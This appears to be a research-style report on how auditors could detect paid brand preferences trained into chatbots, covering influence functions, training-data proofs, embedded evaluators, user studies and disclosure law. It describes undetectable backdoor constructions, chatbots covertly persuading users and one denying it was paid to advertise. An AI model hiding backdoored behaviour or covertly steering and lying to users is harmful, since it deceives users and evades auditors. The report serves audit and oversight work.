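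Suppose a toy model has a single weight. A training example pushes the weight up with a force of 0.5, the other data resist with a stiffness of 10, and each unit of upward movement raises the log probability by 2. The example's influence is 2 × 0.5 / 10 = 0.1. An example that pushed a tenth as hard would have an influence of 0.01.

*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes several methods that need less computation, some of which work on large language models. It also cites a comparison in which no method was best at every task. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library for this kind of tracing in large models.

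Checking the estimates is expensive because it still requires retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours for this step (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $11,400. A regulator could afford this, but not the repeated pretraining of a commercial model, so in practice the check is limited to fine-tuning or to small replicas.

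Influence functions have one advantage over reading when the text never names the brand. They depend on how an example changes the weights rather than on its content, so in principle a list of numbers could score highly as an influence on the model's preference for Fennick. But that preference may come from thousands of examples, each with an influence smaller than the error in the estimate. Even if a list did score highly, an auditor couldn't tell why.

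Adding up the scores for each supplier's data would help with both problems, because random errors would partly cancel out and the auditor would know whose data to investigate. The developer could then repeat the fine-tuning without that supplier's data, and the auditor could ask the shoe questions again. If Fennick's mention rate fell from 19% to 12%, the auditor would have measured the baseline that a black-box audit can only estimate. The result would show which data caused the preference, but not whether anyone had paid for it.

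| Method | Access needed | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill to Detect | Original model; suspect's output probabilities | A consistent preference on an unknown subject, even one learned from text that never names it | Weak preferences, and perhaps those planted in other ways |
| Comparing weights | Two versions with a common origin | Subjects that fine-tuning emphasised | Anything absent from the test conversations |
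| Comparing activations | Both versions' weights | The subject of narrow fine-tuning, including a preference learned from numbers | Small additions to broad fine-tuning |
| Crosscoders | Both models' weights, even if their designs differ | Features that only one model uses | Preferences that both models share |
| Introspection adapter | Weights; hundreds of altered copies to train it | Habits that the model does not normally admit | The aim behind them; it also reports habits that don't exist |
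| Natural language autoencoder | Weights; costly training | Motives that the answers don't reveal | The motive, in most attempts; it also invents details |
| Counting brand names | Training data and the pages originally collected | Brands that the developer repeated unusually often | Favourable framing, and any text that doesn't name the brand |
| Screening by a model | Training data, ideally with suppliers' names | Favourable mentions, by brand and supplier | Preferences carried by unrelated text |
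| Influence functions | Weights and training data | Examples that made an answer more likely, in principle whatever their wording | Effects spread thinly over many examples |
| Retraining without suspect data | Training data, training software and computing power | How much that data changed the mention rate | The effect of any data left in |

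## Could a developer prove that nobody paid?

No developer can prove that nobody paid, because a secret payment may leave no record. But a developer can let outsiders examine its model, training records and accounts together, which would make a payment much harder to hide. The outside evaluators who started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 have some of the access they would need for this, but they are looking for other things.

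"Nobody paid" combines three claims:

- The model shows no unexplained preference for a brand.
- Nobody designed a training step to create one.
- Nobody gave money or any other benefit in return for one.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. If Fennick pays but the training fails, the model shows no preference. An engineer who runs in Fennick shoes might add pages about them to the training data without being offered any money. And if Fennick bribes a contractor who rates answers, the developer can truthfully say that it took no money and did not design the preference.

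The claims also need different evidence. Questioning the model and comparing it with a baseline can support the claim about preference. The claim about design needs records of what went into training and who chose it. The claim about payment needs contracts, accounts and testimony from people who would know.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 3,000 questions in which Fennick's shoe is plainly the wrong choice, because the listed alternatives are lighter, cheaper and better reviewed. The chatbot never recommends it. The true rate of such steering, *p*, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no steering in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the auditor looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

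$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An auditor who finds no steered answers in 3,000 trials can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If a million people asked such questions, up to about 1,000 steered answers would still be consistent with that result.

The limit holds only for questions like those the auditor asked. If 30 of the 3,000 came from beginners, the limit for beginners is 3/30, or about 10%. If none did, the test provides no limit for beginners. Asking 300 questions ten times each is also not equivalent to 3,000 independent trials.

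The rule also works only if the auditor can recognise steering in a single answer. No single answer would reveal a payment that lifts Fennick's mention rate from 12% to 19%, so the auditor has to compare versions of the model. If each version mentions Fennick in 12% of 5,000 answers, the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.3 percentage points either way. On the earlier assumptions about traffic and the price of a click, a gain of 1.3 points would be worth $26,000 a month to Fennick.

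Collecting about 810,000 answers per version would shrink that margin to 0.1 points and cost $16,200 in total, at one cent per answer. But news about a brand and ordinary changes in training can move its mention rate by far more than 0.1 points, so the auditor would mostly be measuring those effects.

### Could a preference be undetectable?

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that someone who trains a model can sometimes hide a behaviour that no feasible test will find. In their example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. Snoogle delivers an accurate model with a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few digits of their application so that the model approves it.

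One of their two constructions can add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, so an auditor who can only ask the model questions would have to forge a signature to find even one input that exposes the backdoor.

The other construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. Snoogle runs the honest training procedure on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for models based on random features and for networks with a single hidden layer, both far simpler than a chatbot. The proofs also assume that no computer can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice, in a reasonable time.

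These results have limited relevance to a brand preference. To be undetectable in this sense, a backdoored model has to behave like an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs, so the inputs that trigger the backdoor must be vanishingly rare. A paid preference for Fennick has to show up in ordinary answers about shoes, so an auditor with an honestly trained copy could find it by comparing the two models. Goldwasser and colleagues also expect that backdoors planted by altering the training data would probably be detectable, and altering the data is the obvious way to carry out paid placement.

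The theorem matters more where a seller supplies part of the model's input, as the loan applicants do. It also means that inspecting the weights and finding nothing cannot by itself prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss one remedy, verifying the training itself, with random numbers from a source the trainer doesn't control. They point out that this works when a customer specifies the procedure and only rents somebody else's computers. It is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as a chatbot's developer does in choosing the data, the procedure and the goals.

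### Records of what went into training

Developers' public descriptions of their training data are a poor substitute for records. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers tend to make general claims that nobody can verify, especially about fine-tuning and reward models, which score answers during training. In the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning was also the stage that needed the fewest examples to make a model promote a brand.

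A useful record would list each batch of data's supplier, the date it arrived, the rule used to select it, how many times the developer repeated it and who approved it. A separate log would cover the reward instructions, which define a good answer for human or AI raters. A sentence added to those instructions applies to every answer the raters score, so an auditor should be able to see who added it and why.

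A dishonest developer could rewrite these logs later. To rule that out, a developer can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and deposit the hashes with an outside body on the day of training. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has changed the logs since, but not that they were accurate when they were written.

### Proof of training data

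An auditor also needs to know that the declared data really produced the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure that establishes this a proof of training data. The developer hands over the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor then makes several checks:

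- **Memorisation.** A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. The auditor measures this advantage on a sample of the declared data at each checkpoint. It should jump at the checkpoint that follows the stretch of training in which the developer says it used that data.
- **Order.** The developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one example would scramble the order, so a developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
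- **Retraining.** The auditor repeats selected stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

The checks on memorisation and order add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. Retraining takes more, so the auditor can retrain only a few stretches of the run.

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a small early language model, by secretly adding text to one of the 18 stretches of training between checkpoints. The memorisation check missed the addition because the auditor can only test text that the developer has declared. But the weights had moved suspiciously far during that stretch, and repeating that part of the training confirmed that something was wrong.

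The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a stretch, or about 25 million tokens. The pretraining experiment with printers used an estimated one million tokens per comparison, or 0.2% of a stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a modest amount of data added in a few places and can't yet find inserted backdoors.

Small additions are hard to find partly because tiny rounding differences in the hardware normally leave two identical training runs with slightly different weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed those differences for models about the size of GPT-2. An exact rerun would expose even a small undeclared addition, but the auditor would have to repeat the training.

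The method by Choi and colleagues also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates the text during training, so nobody can specify it in advance. Someone could reward answers for naming a brand at that stage, and the method wouldn't cover it. The developer also has to show the auditor its data, code and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a similar check based on encrypted checkpoints, warns that commercial concerns may make developers reluctant to share them.

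Even a perfect proof would show only which data produced the model. A developer that took Fennick's money and repeated its pages seven times could declare every copy and pass. The proof would still be useful, because an auditor searching the declared data for favoured brands would know it was the data the developer really used.

### What developers must publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Developers name the large public datasets they used, say whether they licensed material from rights holders, and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of text.

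The template gives the quantity of text only in three broad bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a million tokens about Fennick would make no visible difference. If the listed domains included a review site that praises Fennick, readers still wouldn't learn how often the developer had repeated its pages.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. Developers must identify the sources or owners of the data and say whether they bought or licensed it. They must also say whether they cleaned or modified it, and why.

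Both rules cover money the developer pays for data, but neither would expose Fennick's deal, because neither requires the developer to report money it receives for using data. California's requirement to state a purpose comes closest to covering motive, but a developer could truthfully write that it repeated pages "to improve quality" if that was the reason for most of them. The summaries would be more useful to an investigator who already had internal records and wanted to check whether the company had described its data honestly.

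### Examining contracts and payments

Financial auditors already look for undisclosed deals by reading contracts, tracing payments to bank records, asking business partners to confirm terms directly, and having executives sign statements about what they have told the auditors. For paid placement in weights, they would also need to look for benefits other than cash, such as a chip supplier's discount or a publisher's unusually cheap licence.

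An ordinary financial audit could easily miss such a deal, because it looks mainly for errors large enough to mislead investors. The invented deal with Fennick was worth $140,000 a month, less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's monthly advertising revenue at the end of August. The developer would therefore have to commission a separate examination of whether anyone had paid, covering payments of any size.

Looking for payments alone would turn up too many suspects. So many companies advertise in ChatGPT that a brand with an unexplained gain of 6 points may well have paid OpenAI for something. The auditor has to read each contract's terms and compare its date with the training log. If Fennick signed an advertising contract in March and somebody increased the number of times its pages were repeated in the training data in April, the person who approved the change should be able to explain it.

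A payment that never passes through the developer's books is much harder to find. If Fennick bribed a rating contractor, the evidence would be in the contractor's bank account. The developer could require suppliers by contract to let it inspect their records, but that wouldn't cover their workers' personal finances. Comparing ratings across suppliers and across individual raters would probably be more productive.

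### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders have recently gained some of the access that such an examination would require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is dangerous or commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. The same arrangement would also suit confidential contracts.

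On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Safety risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays |
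| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; some findings published |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
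| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks, unpaid |

None of these assignments covers commercial influence. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms. If a developer trained a model to recommend Fennick, the model would not be subverting those mechanisms by doing so.

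Some of the access would help a commercial audit, though. According to OpenAI's post, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors can receive checkpoints, source code and training data if their work requires them. METR will be able to read answers the model wrote during the reinforcement learning run, the stage that proof of training data can't cover. Someone with those answers and their scores could check whether the model got a higher reward for naming a particular brand.

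Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model misses problems that arise earlier in development. The same argument applies to paid placement, because an auditor who is there from the start can keep the baseline that one who arrives after training has to reconstruct.

METR's right to publish its findings on Anthropic is limited. Anthropic reportedly cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any findings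 depended heavily on the missing material.

OpenAI's terms are tighter in several respects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

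The limits on talking to staff would matter most in a search for secret payments, where an employee or an old message could be the best evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

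Critics also question the evaluators' independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors work under professional rules and can lose their licences. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

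### What an honest developer could do now

A developer that wanted to be believed could combine these methods without waiting for new technology:

1. Before training, it deposits hashes of its data and reward instructions with an outside body, and it adds the hashes of checkpoints as training proceeds.
2. It logs every later change to the data or the instructions, with the name of the person who approved it and the reason.
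3. Technical auditors compare brands' shares of the training text with their shares of the pages originally collected, total the recommendations in fine-tuning data by supplier, and rerun a random selection of training stretches.
4. They question the old and new versions about a wide range of products, and use Distill to Detect or a similar method to look for preferences that nobody has thought to ask about.
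5. Accountants examine contracts, discounts and payments, and compare their dates with the training log.
6. Executives and the heads of the data teams sign a statement that nobody has given or promised anything in return for favourable training. Employees get a protected way to tell the auditors otherwise.
7. The auditors publish their conclusions and list what they could not examine.

A clean result should reassure people more if the audit would catch most secret deals. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in 100 has sold a preference, and that the audit catches four out of five such deals and never flags an honest company. Of 10,000 audited developers, all 9,900 honest ones and 20 of the 100 dishonest ones would pass. The chance that a developer with a clean result had sold a preference would be about 0.2%, down from 1% before the audit. If the audit caught only one deal in five,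 the chance would still be about 0.8%.

Nobody has measured the real figure. Researchers could estimate it by planting brand preferences in test models and fake contracts in a set of accounts, then having auditors look for them without knowing what was planted. The four-team experiment with a hidden objective did something similar for the technical half of the audit.

The audit would be weakest against a small preference that a few people had agreed on in conversation, especially if they created it through reinforcement learning or a supplier. Such a deal would leave little trace in the contracts, the declared data or the model's answers. Somebody would still have to change the training and somebody would have to benefit, and a signed statement would make it riskier for both to lie. The developer would also have to repeat the audit for each new model, because a clean result for one version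 doesn't cover the data and instructions behind the next.

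## Do people and shopping agents notice, and do labels help?

Most people don't notice when a chatbot promotes products in its answers, and in studies, "Sponsored" labels have done little to protect them. But shopping agents choose labelled products less often, which gives sellers a reason to prefer influence without a label.

In the shopping experiments with people, researchers steered the models with written instructions, not by training them. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) used a GPT-4 shopping assistant and two products, and later experiments have used much larger catalogues. People see only the answers, so promotion should be about as hard to notice when it comes from training, if the text is similar. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to trained models, because an instruction can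 tell a model to push one product hard in a single conversation, while a seller of placement in the weights would probably want something milder.

### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. The researchers registered their predictions beforehand. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time, a baseline that outside auditors usually lack.

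One group used an ordinary search page. The others each talked to one of five leading models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
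|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The persuading chatbots raised the selection rate for sponsored books to about 41 percentage points above chance, compared with 2 points for the search page. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, so most of the effect came from what the models wrote. The five models were about equally persuasive.

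Hiding the persuasion cut the gain to about 21 points but made people much less likely to notice. Anyone paying for a secret preference in the weights would probably accept the smaller gain to avoid detection.

The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, but praise did not predict which conversations ended with the choice of a sponsored book. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and unenthusiastic descriptions of them. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused the choices.

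The stakes were low. When offered $1 instead of the book they had chosen, more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. People would presumably take more care when buying a washing machine. The experiments also covered only one kind of product and a single session. But a real advertiser could target the people most likely to respond, which might make its promotion more effective.

### Why the labels did so little

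The labels and warning lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors imply a 95% range from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the labels and warning may have had some effect. But even a 12-point reduction would have left most of the 41-point gain in place.

One likely reason is that the labels showed which books were sponsored but didn't mark the arguments used to sell them. The models used almost the same tactics with labels as without, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A caveat about a rival book, for example, carried no label, although it may have done more to sell the sponsored book than any praise.

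Fuller disclosure worked better in a political experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people they were talking to an AI made no difference, probably because at least 98% of them already knew. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its aim, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

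This suggests that people can resist persuasion better when they know its purpose and method. But the book buyers had also been warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, and most still chose one of them. The level of detail in the disclosure may explain the difference, or people may be more guarded about politics than about novels.

### Advertisements in everyday answers

People who aren't shopping may be even less alert to advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) told 179 people that the study was about a chatbot's personality, then had them use the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones written into the answers, and some saw the same kind with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

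About half of the people who received the link did not notice it, and only four clicked it. Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more credible and helpful than people who saw no advertisements. Some had mistaken the advertisers' links for references. Ratings were lower when the "Sponsored" link was shown. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about such advertisements, raises the same problem, that an advertisement inside an answer may read smoothly until somebody marks it as sponsored. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore conclude that labels make the product worse.

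When people learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative and intrusive, and some felt tricked. One had asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it had said no. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a small survey of 48 people, in which 65% called advertisements in AI answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. High ratings from people who don't know about the advertising therefore don't show that they would agree to it.

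Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users. A discussant notes in slides on the website of the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, that this small sample makes the study's null results less convincing. The discussant also asks whether sponsored search results would have produced similar reactions. The chatbot advertised nearly eight times per conversation on average, probably far more than a commercial one would, so people might notice occasional advertisements even less.

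### When software does the shopping

A shopping agent compares products and buys one for its user, who may never see the alternatives. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test how such agents choose. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each looked at pages of eight products, such as toothpastes or fitness watches, and picked one to buy. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags, such as "Sponsored" or the shop's endorsement, "Overall Pick".

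They estimated a number *β* for each tag's effect on each model. If a model would choose an untagged product with probability *p*, the tag changes that probability to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\beta}}$$

For GPT-4.1, *β* for "Sponsored" is −0.248, so $e^{\beta}$ is 0.78. If the model would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the "Sponsored" tag lowers that to 0.078 / 0.978, or 8.0%. The last column below shows how much cheaper a product would have to be to make up for the tag, based on the models' estimated sensitivity to price.

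| Agent | No tag | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" | Price cut that offsets "Sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 8.9% | 24.3% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8.0% | 19.9% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 7.9% | 42.6% | 11% |

Fennick would have to cut the price of a $100 pair of shoes by $8 to $14 to make up for the sales it loses to the tag. An ordinary advertisement can still be worth buying because it also gets the shoe a better position. With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top would let Fennick roughly double its price without losing sales. If Fennick could get the same prominence without the tag, it would avoid the tag's penalty.

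A preference in the agent's own weights would leave no label for the agent to penalize. A shop could also avoid a label by selling its endorsement secretly, which would raise Fennick's share from 10% to between 20% and 43%. An honest label would lower it to 8% or 9%. Sellers stand to gain more from avoiding labels as people leave more of their shopping to agents like these.

The penalty also appeared when the agents received a plain list of product data instead of a web page. It may not last, because model updates can change such behaviour. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Agents may also behave differently when the platform's interests conflict with the user's. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a flight-booking test in which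 15 of 23 models favoured a costlier sponsored option more than half the time.

### Can paid promotion help the buyer?

Paid promotion can help people find something useful they would otherwise have missed. One participant in the study by Tang and colleagues had never thought of using a travel website until the chatbot advertised one. Promotion could also help a newcomer with a good product, because models often choose a familiar brand over an unknown one with identical specifications. If Fennick makes the best shoe for flat feet but the shoe barely appears in the model's training data, paying to have it mentioned could benefit runners as well as Fennick.

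The book experiments offer some support for this view. People who had talked to a persuading chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book instead of taking the dollar. But the software chose each sponsored book at random from five the chatbot had found to match the request, and steering somebody from one suitable book to another does little harm. Real sponsors pay for their place, and a company with an inferior shoe may have more need to pay than one with a shoe that models already recommend.

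Learning about the sponsorship also changed some people's minds. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1 point in the search-page group. People influenced by a secret preference in a model's weights don't get this chance to reconsider.

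### Can users serve as detectors?

Individual users are bad at detecting bias in a chatbot. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, only 14.6% of people reported any bias. The published figures imply that about 10% reported bias when the chatbot just listed sponsored books first, so the hidden persuasion raised the rate by about 5 percentage points.

Reports from many users could still reveal a difference. By the formula for comparing mention rates, a sample of about 660 users of each version would detect a rise in reports from 10% to 15% of users 80% of the time. But the hidden persuasion also raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by about 14 points. Fennick's gain was only 7 points in mentions, so it would probably produce a smaller rise in complaints, and an auditor could count the mentions directly.

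*You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) advises users to look for disclosure text and sudden changes of tone, and to be more suspicious of little-known brands. A trained preference may produce neither disclosure text nor a change of tone. Users who distrust little-known brands would wrongly suspect honest newcomers and miss a market leader that had paid for placement.

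Some participants in the earlier study assumed that the chatbot mentioned brands because of its training. If the brands had been placed in the model's weights for payment, that explanation would be correct, but the participants would still have no way of knowing about the payment.

### Could a label correct a trained preference?

Even an honest developer would struggle to label the right answers. Suppose it has taken Fennick's money and wants to disclose the effect. In every 100 answers, the model recommends Fennick 19 times, and 7 of those recommendations are due to the payment, but the developer can't tell which 7. If it labels all 19, 12 of the labels will be on recommendations that the payment didn't cause. It will also miss answers that don't mention Fennick but are more critical of a rival because of the payment.

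*Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of generative engine optimization, proposes labelling an answer when its sources contain commercial signals, such as affiliate links or sponsorship tags. That could work when a chatbot retrieves sponsored pages, but a preference in the model's weights can affect an answer without any such page, so it would not trigger the label.

A notice on every answer about shoes would fit the problem better. It could say that Fennick paid to influence the model's training and explain how. The political experiment gives some reason to think this would help, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that such disclosures depend on honest reporting and may lose their effect as people get used to them. Even a reader who took the notice seriously would not know which shoe the model would have recommended without the payment. The developer would have to retrain the model without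 the paid material to find out, and could then offer that version instead.

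## What do disclosure laws require when there is no advertisement to label?

A company that pays for a chatbot's recommendation must usually disclose the payment to shoppers under existing consumer law, even if the answer contains nothing that looks like an advertisement. In the United States and the European Union, this duty depends mainly on whether the company paid and whether shoppers would take the recommendation for impartial advice. The law is less clear about which firm has to disclose the payment, and it does little to help regulators discover it.

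Suppose Fennick, a shoe company, pays a developer to add 500 favourable examples to a chatbot's fine-tuning data. Six months later, a runner asks the chatbot which shoe to buy, and it recommends the Fennick Glide 3 without an advertising label. Everything in its answer about the shoe is true. Nobody has documented a real sale of this kind, so this section applies rules written for other media.

### Would the silence be deceptive in the United States?

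Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions about a product. Leaving out information can be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

The runner's case seems to meet this test. She asked the chatbot for advice, and its answer left out a fact that affects how far she should trust it. The book experiments by Salvi and colleagues provide some evidence that such facts are material, since some people changed their minds about keeping a book when they learned that it was sponsored. A developer's lawyers could reply that many ChatGPT users already suspect paid placement, so a reasonable user would not assume the advice was impartial. That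 defence would be harder to make if the company had told its users that the advice was impartial.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) oppose wider FTC powers over AI. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, they argue that most chatbot answers are non-commercial speech, which the agency should not police. But even they make an exception for product advice based on a hidden financial interest, which they compare to a search engine's failure to mark sponsored results.

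The developer's promises also matter. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) explains that for an implied claim that isn't clear on its face, the FTC needs evidence of how consumers understand it, such as a survey. A slogan like "Meet your thinking partner" is too vague to be false. Altman's pledge that OpenAI will not accept money to influence ChatGPT's answers is specific, and so is Anthropic's promise that advertisers have no influence on Claude's. If either company took Fennick's money, the FTC could rely on that company's promise, whereas a developer that had promised nothing would be harder to pursue.

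### The chatbot as a paid endorser

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how Section 5 applies to influencers, reviewers and others who recommend products. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of somebody other than the advertiser. The endorser can be an institution or something that only appears to be a person, such as a computer-generated influencer. A chatbot's recommendation could fit this definition, but no FTC example covers a preference produced by training.

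Disclosure laws require disclosure of a connection between an endorser and a seller if the audience would not expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. Customers expect a shop's own assistant to steer them to the shop's products, so it can do this without a special notice, but they don't expect the same from a general-purpose chatbot.

Under the Guides, an influencer must disclose that Fennick paid them even if they would have praised the shoe anyway. The FTC would therefore not have to determine which of the chatbot's recommendations resulted from the payment, because all of them come from an adviser with an undisclosed connection to Fennick.

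Under the Guides, advertisers, endorsers and intermediaries such as advertising agencies may also all be liable. Fennick therefore couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the developer controls what appears on the screen. The disclosure should be hard to miss and, in an interactive medium, unavoidable, so it would have to appear with the recommendation to the runner rather than only in the developer's annual report.

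The FTC's 2015 statement on deceptively formatted advertisements leads to a similar result for a different reason. It covers promotional material that looks like news, reviews or other independent content, which can mislead people about its source even if its product claims are accurate. The source matters because people treat an advertiser's claims with more caution. The truth of the chatbot's remarks about the Glide 3 would therefore be no defence.

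The Guides and the 2015 statement are the FTC's interpretations of Section 5, not separate laws, so in court the agency would still have to prove that the runner's chatbot was deceptive under the general test.

### From search engines to paid rankings

Search engines once raised a similar problem. In 2002, after a complaint by the consumer group Commercial Alert, FTC staff wrote to search companies about paid placement and paid inclusion. Paid placement meant that a website bought a higher position in the results. Paid inclusion meant that it paid to be in the search engine's index, or to have its pages checked more often, with no guaranteed position. Staff recommended that the companies clearly mark paid placements and clearly explain paid inclusion.

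The distinction carries over to training fairly well. If Fennick pays for examples that teach a model to prefer its shoes, it is buying placement. If it pays only to have its accurate product pages included in the pretraining text, that is closer to inclusion, and a general explanation might be enough. But the boundary is less clear in a model, because repeating the pages in training can make the model prefer the shoes even if nobody agreed on a rank.

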